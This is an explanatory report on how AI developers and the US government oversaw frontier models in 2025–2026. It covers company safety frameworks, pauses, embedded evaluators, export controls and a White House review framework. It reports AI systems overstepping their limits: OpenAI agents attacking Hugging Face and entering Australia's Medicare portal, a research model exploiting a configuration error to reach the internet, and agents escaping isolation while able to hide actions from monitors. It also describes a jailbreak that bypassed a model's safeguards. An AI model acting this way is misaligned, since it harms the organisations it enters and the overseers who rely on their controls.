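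China would probably give up more under this agreement, because its developers have published the weights of several of their strongest models while leading American companies keep theirs closed. It would have reason to ask for something in return, such as access to restricted American models for defending its hospitals and power grids.

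## How developers govern themselves, and their record

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to use or sell. At both companies, executives make the final decision and don't need outside approval.

### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its rules and defines its High and Critical levels. A head of preparedness leads the technical work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews the staff's reports on each model and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection (OpenAI). The company's leaders can reject its advice, but the board can reverse their decision. A board committee oversees the process.

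In December 2025 OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported. The council is advisory.

Anthropic's process centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

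The Trust is meant to represent the public's interest. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would elect a majority of the company's board within four years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff working under the Preparedness Framework | Internal experts |
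| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | The company's leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Reverse a decision | Approve changes to the policy, and approve some Risk Reports |
| What the Trust can do | No equivalent | Elect directors, request an outside review and approve the reviewers |

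Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic's employees can object, anonymously if they wish, but they cannot block a release. If a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so they could notice if the public version left out something important. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

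Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting duties. The same person approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. A nuclear site, by contrast, must keep its accounting staff independent of production. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

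A commenter on the 2023 post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Anthropic made it somewhat stronger in April 2026 by letting it request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Its main power is still electing directors, which is too slow to stop a particular release.

### The case for self-governance

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff can see the training data, test the model at intervals during training and run it without safeguards. OpenAI also monitors a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. An outside body would need access to the same computers to do this.

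Developers can also act much faster than a government agency that has to request documents and open a case. Under the rules OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In November the company described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

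Developers can revise a rule as soon as they learn it is wrong. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. When readers pointed out that its new threshold for automated research was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified it within six weeks. By comparison, US regulators took more than two years to turn their interim rule on dangerous microbes into a final one.

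A developer can also act where no law exists. OpenAI interrupted its training in August 2026, although no federal law required it to.

These are strong reasons for the developer to run the tests and control the off switch, but weaker reasons for it to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that requires judging other people's interests as well as knowing the model. An outside body could also require a 35-second shutdown and test it without having to operate the switch itself.

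### The case against

A developer profits from a release but would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless other people gain at least $3 billion from it. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release looks profitable.

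Competition adds to this pressure, since a developer that delays may lose the market to rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

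The developer also interprets its own rules. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but the announcement did not apply to its newest model. Under its policy, a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold. So Anthropic could reach the threshold as a company without having to get that review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) notes that the announcement came just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It also notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

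Developers can also rewrite their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The change was probably sensible, but an outside regulator could have asked whether Anthropic should hire more testers instead.

Finally, the people who would suffer from a mistake never agreed to the risk. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The poll suggests that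 many people would accept less risk than the developers do, though it can't determine how safe a particular model is.

### When developers held back

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public is good evidence that a developer can restrain itself. No law required it, and the model would have been valuable to many customers. But only nine weeks later, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public.

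#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

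On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, and they found several. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI said an agent could not easily use any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

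OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but announced this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, disclosed weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of actions hidden from monitoring (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

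The pauses were costly and led to real improvements, but they came after serious failures, and OpenAI alone decided when its systems were safe enough to restart.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause to repair a security system, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. But it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which made the decision less expensive, and shelving a release doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally.

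On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect its model weights and raise its standards for how models behave, and that it moved dozens of employees to security and monitoring. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

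Anthropic had only recently gone public, and its share price rose 8% after the announcement. That weakens the assumption that investors always punish caution, though one day's trading doesn't show that they will tolerate a long delay.

#### The missing framework

OpenAI has not kept every promise it made during the pauses. On 18 August it said it would develop its Preparedness Framework further. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the existing rules were out of date. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version.

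In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), and in November it described its safeguards from training to release. Neither document replaces the framework's rules on which dangers require which protections. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law (OpenAI (2026)).

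### When promises failed

#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. It removed this pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

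Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations:

- It has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, or will have one very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

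A single careless competitor can release Anthropic from both promises. If that competitor is close behind, Anthropic has no clear lead, and if its safeguards are weak, Anthropic doesn't have to match the careful companies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and its November delay supports this.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, since a pause by one company might only send customers and researchers to a worse one. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A pledge is most useful when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. Anthropic publicly announced and explained the change, but nobody outside the company could prevent it.

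The replacement may have one advantage. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it goes ahead itself. This could help governments decide when to intervene.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until September.

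How serious this delay was depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it withheld important information from a government whose system its agent had entered. If it discovered the entry only while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, the main failure was in its monitoring. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents as a result of the review, which suggests its monitoring had missed a great deal.

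OpenAI's contract for trusted biology users requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A similar rule for OpenAI would have required it to tell Australia within a day of suspecting the entry. But such a deadline helps only if the company is looking for problems, so the rule would also need to require monitoring.

### Outside scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

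The 16 companies scored a little over 50% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security could score zero. Security sometimes justifies secrecy, but the public then can't tell whether a company keeps its promises. The scores also predate the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's high score shows that a company can document its commitments well and still fail to contain its models.

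The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on a broad range of safety practices. In December 2025 its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so its choice of questions probably favours caution, but it publishes its grading method.

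Anthropic also grades its own progress on a published list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not firm commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of people it had paid to do the same work. The goal is difficult and useful, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and declared it a success.

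### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower progress at the most advanced AI companies. He proposed three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

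#### Who pays and who publishes

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies were already business partners. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of relationship in an open letter. An evaluator that depends on a developer for other business has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

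On 5 October, both companies were also still asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to people who spoke to Reuters, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings without such control. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

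That month OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published. But evaluators will learn less if employees fear they could be fired for talking to them.

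#### What access they got

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working inside the company. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to a few types of information such as customer data and model design. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove passages in categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

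These are good terms, but they did not stop Anthropic from removing key evidence from METR's November report. Six people can also examine only a small part of what a large company does. Anthropic compares the six to the examiners that regulators place inside big banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and follow procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation.

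OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company, whether models have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

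OpenAI gives each evaluator the access that OpenAI considers necessary for that evaluation. Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of this promise, but he still welcomes them because the evaluators are credible and the questions are important.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. Unlimited access would not solve this problem. Evaluators inside a company can partly compensate by studying how staff use a model. They can then warn the public, but they can't stop a release.

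### Why developers ask for regulation

Developers have also asked governments to regulate them. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. Rivals would then have to meet the same standard, which would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.

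Critics think large companies ask for regulation because it protects them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler made a general version of this argument in 1971, writing that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

The cost of compliance can favour large companies. Suppose a safety assessment costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on the assessment, but a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A weak national law could also help large companies if it replaced stricter state laws. AP reports that members of Congress have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace such laws.

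Regulators can reduce the burden on start-ups by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models, and Anthropic's policy says smaller companies should be spared unnecessary costs. But exempting companies based on size alone would be risky, because a small company can adapt a powerful open-weight model and make it more dangerous.

A company may also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else. The rules that large AI developers support are evidence of whether they mainly want protection from competitors. A rule requiring paperwork they already do would cost them little and might keep others out. A regulator with the power to refuse their releases could cost them billions of dollars, so supporting one would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

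## US government intervention in access to models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models. Ten days later the government used a different legal power against Anthropic, and the company switched off its two strongest released models for everyone.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after cancelling an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, designates these models after consulting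 other officials.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The government's 30 days therefore come before the developer's first outside partners get the model. A developer that gives those partners access a month before public release would need to have the model ready about two months before that release.

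The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But it does not change the powers federal agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had been testing AI models since the Biden administration. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements with developers and was then told to take the announcement down.

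### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

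Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 am in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

The same letter would have had little effect on an open-weight model.

#### Is using a model an export?

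Lutnick relied on export controls, which limit what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. This letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order could cover Anthropic's own employees who are foreign nationals.

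Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner's access.

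It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since customers never receive the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that foreign developers could copy a model through distillation. It responds that export rules already tolerate a similar risk. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The legal basis for restricting ordinary customers therefore looks weak. The government has a stronger case for restricting employees who handle the weights, because the weights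 are the technology itself.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on the question.

#### The jailbreak

Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says a US company had warned senior officials about it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

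Anthropic believed the jailbreak unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one specific case. The company also believed the same method worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. If such a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, Anthropic argued, developers could hardly release anything new. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

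Anthropic was probably right that no developer could promise a model without jailbreaks. But a jailbreak is more dangerous when the model's safeguards block stronger abilities, so finding the same weakness in GPT-5.5 does not show that the two models were equally risky. Comparing what each model could do once jailbroken would provide much better evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the government's account to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny the report about Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, which the June order had left out.

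Kessler also acknowledged that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The government could therefore cut off every foreign user's access to a model with fewer internal checks than it needs to decide on a single export licence.

#### How the controls ended

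Anthropic and the government then negotiated daily. Lutnick sent two more letters, on 26 and 30 June, which lifted the controls in stages.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | Licence required for all foreign nationals |
| 26 June | No licence required for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
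| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 under the letter of 26 June. Project Glasswing partners abroad that were not on the government's list had to wait longer.

In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not explain what this meant. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

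On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the original controls completely, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An outsider cannot tell from that wording whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or the government had decided it mattered less. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

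According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to address the government's concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. A common scale would be useful because the June dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was.

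### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

The government also slowed OpenAI's next release, but without a formal order. The White House asked the company to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access in the following weeks.

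OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, whereas Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them "government-approved". If OpenAI only shared a list, it still chose its own customers, but if each name needed approval, the government could exclude any customer.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the president's own strategy for winning the AI race.

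On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reports centred on Gold Eagle, a new federal cybersecurity programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) said that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme already required government approval. Other accounts of the same report were more cautious, including Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, which said only that future releases "could" require approval.

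The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This doesn't fully contradict CNBC, because a company could choose to join a programme in which the government then decides who gets access. The June order invited developers to choose partners together with the government, but did not specify who would decide if they disagreed. Anthropic now works with the government to review applications for its most restricted cyber tier.

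### The framework that nobody may photograph

The White House finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final document, so some companies have had to rely on memory.

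People briefed on the meeting said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In Axios' September follow-up, *Scoop* (2026), one source said the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean".

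An AI developer has to ask the government which category it falls into, whereas the owner of a nuclear site can work this out itself. The government tests the developer's model against a secret standard, so a developer that disagrees with the answer has little basis for challenging it.

The reported rules are stricter about the review itself. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, access by the developer's own employees would be limited, and detailed logs would record who had used it. These restrictions are the only part of the framework known to address internal use. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review may miss months of earlier internal use. It may also miss models that the developer does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

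The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. This may help American developers that are trying to catch up, but it leaves out the Chinese models that worry the government most. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some open-weight developers feared losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval, and were not sure whether they could submit their own models for review.

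Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or reveal that one took place. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive". The version of the framework presented in August also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier. By 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to ask for its release.

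### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary commitment that six companies signed on 29 September, which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is public and only one page long. The signatories were the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. They promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering dangers such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons.
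2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. It does not appear to have any legal force.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

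Trump did not give the Force any stated power to enforce the accord. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, has suggested a larger role for government. He said in an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. That arrangement would be much stronger than an audit that only the company sees.

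On 3 December members of the Force met the companies to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would introduce the internal controls. They also committed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for their board committees to have met by then.

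The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An experienced auditor could help them write good standards. But the companies will choose the auditors, and the standards will be internal, so the result could still be close to self-governance.

### Was the government right to act this way?

The best defence of the June suspension is urgency. Instructions for a jailbreak can spread online in hours, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Even a one-week hearing would have given attackers a week to use the method. Anthropic still controlled the models' weights, so a mistaken suspension could be reversed, while a successful attack on a hospital or power grid might do permanent damage.

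The government also has good reasons to keep some things secret. A public letter that described the jailbreak would have taught it to more people. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them and avoid designation. Some of the evidence about foreign attackers may come from spies.

These are good reasons to act before a hearing, but not to deny one afterwards. A laboratory that loses its registration to hold dangerous microbes can appeal, but Anthropic had no comparably clear way to do so. Export rules let companies ask the head of BIS to reconsider many decisions, but this letter came from Lutnick, his superior.

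Export-control decisions are hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did, but this is a much narrower challenge than arguing that a decision was unreasonable. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone does not rule out independent review.

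The government could say in general terms what a covered frontier model can do while keeping the test itself classified. Nuclear security rules are similar. The amount of plutonium that puts a site in Category I is public, but the exact strength of the attack its guards must be able to defeat is confidential.

#### Punishment or caution?

Some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

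Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting Mythos as too dangerous to release.

The evidence fits both explanations. The White House also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that it was worried about more than one company. But Anthropic received an order with threats of prosecution rather than a request. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If officials made these requests before 12 June, Anthropic had some warning and the different treatment is easier to justify. Published criteria would let outsiders judge whether the government treats similar models alike, without guessing at its motives.

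#### How voluntary is voluntary?

Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if its developer did not follow the path in the June order. His statement is the strongest evidence that companies are under pressure to take part in the voluntary system. As an invented example, suppose a company earns $50 million a day from a new model, and refusing a review raises the chance of an 18-day suspension by 10 percentage points. Refusing would cost the company $90 million on average (0.1 × 18 × $50 million), so most companies would accept the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

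A company about to sell shares is especially vulnerable. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public in June, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off Anthropic's models at any time.

Such pressure can still make people safer, and it may have led to earlier testing of several models, including Astra. But a formal licensing system would normally publish its conditions and deadlines and let companies contest a refusal. Under the informal system, companies face much of the pressure of licensing without those protections, and the public cannot tell what the companies agreed to.

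#### Power inside the executive

All the officials who made these decisions answer to the president. The NSA director decides which models the framework covers, the commerce secretary can restrict access to them, and the White House reportedly wants a say in who gets them first. Congress had not passed a law for reviewing frontier models, and no outside body had to approve the June suspension or its end. Leicht had warned about this concentration of power in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI.

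*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use AI are moving out of open politics and into national security. As a result, people outside the United States could lose a service overnight because of a decision their own government had no part in. In June, even close US allies lost access along with everyone else.

The suspension worried members of both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to create a civilian-led oversight system, said this decision-making belonged in an agency "where it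 can be seen and questioned".

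## Licensing, audits and other forms of outside authority

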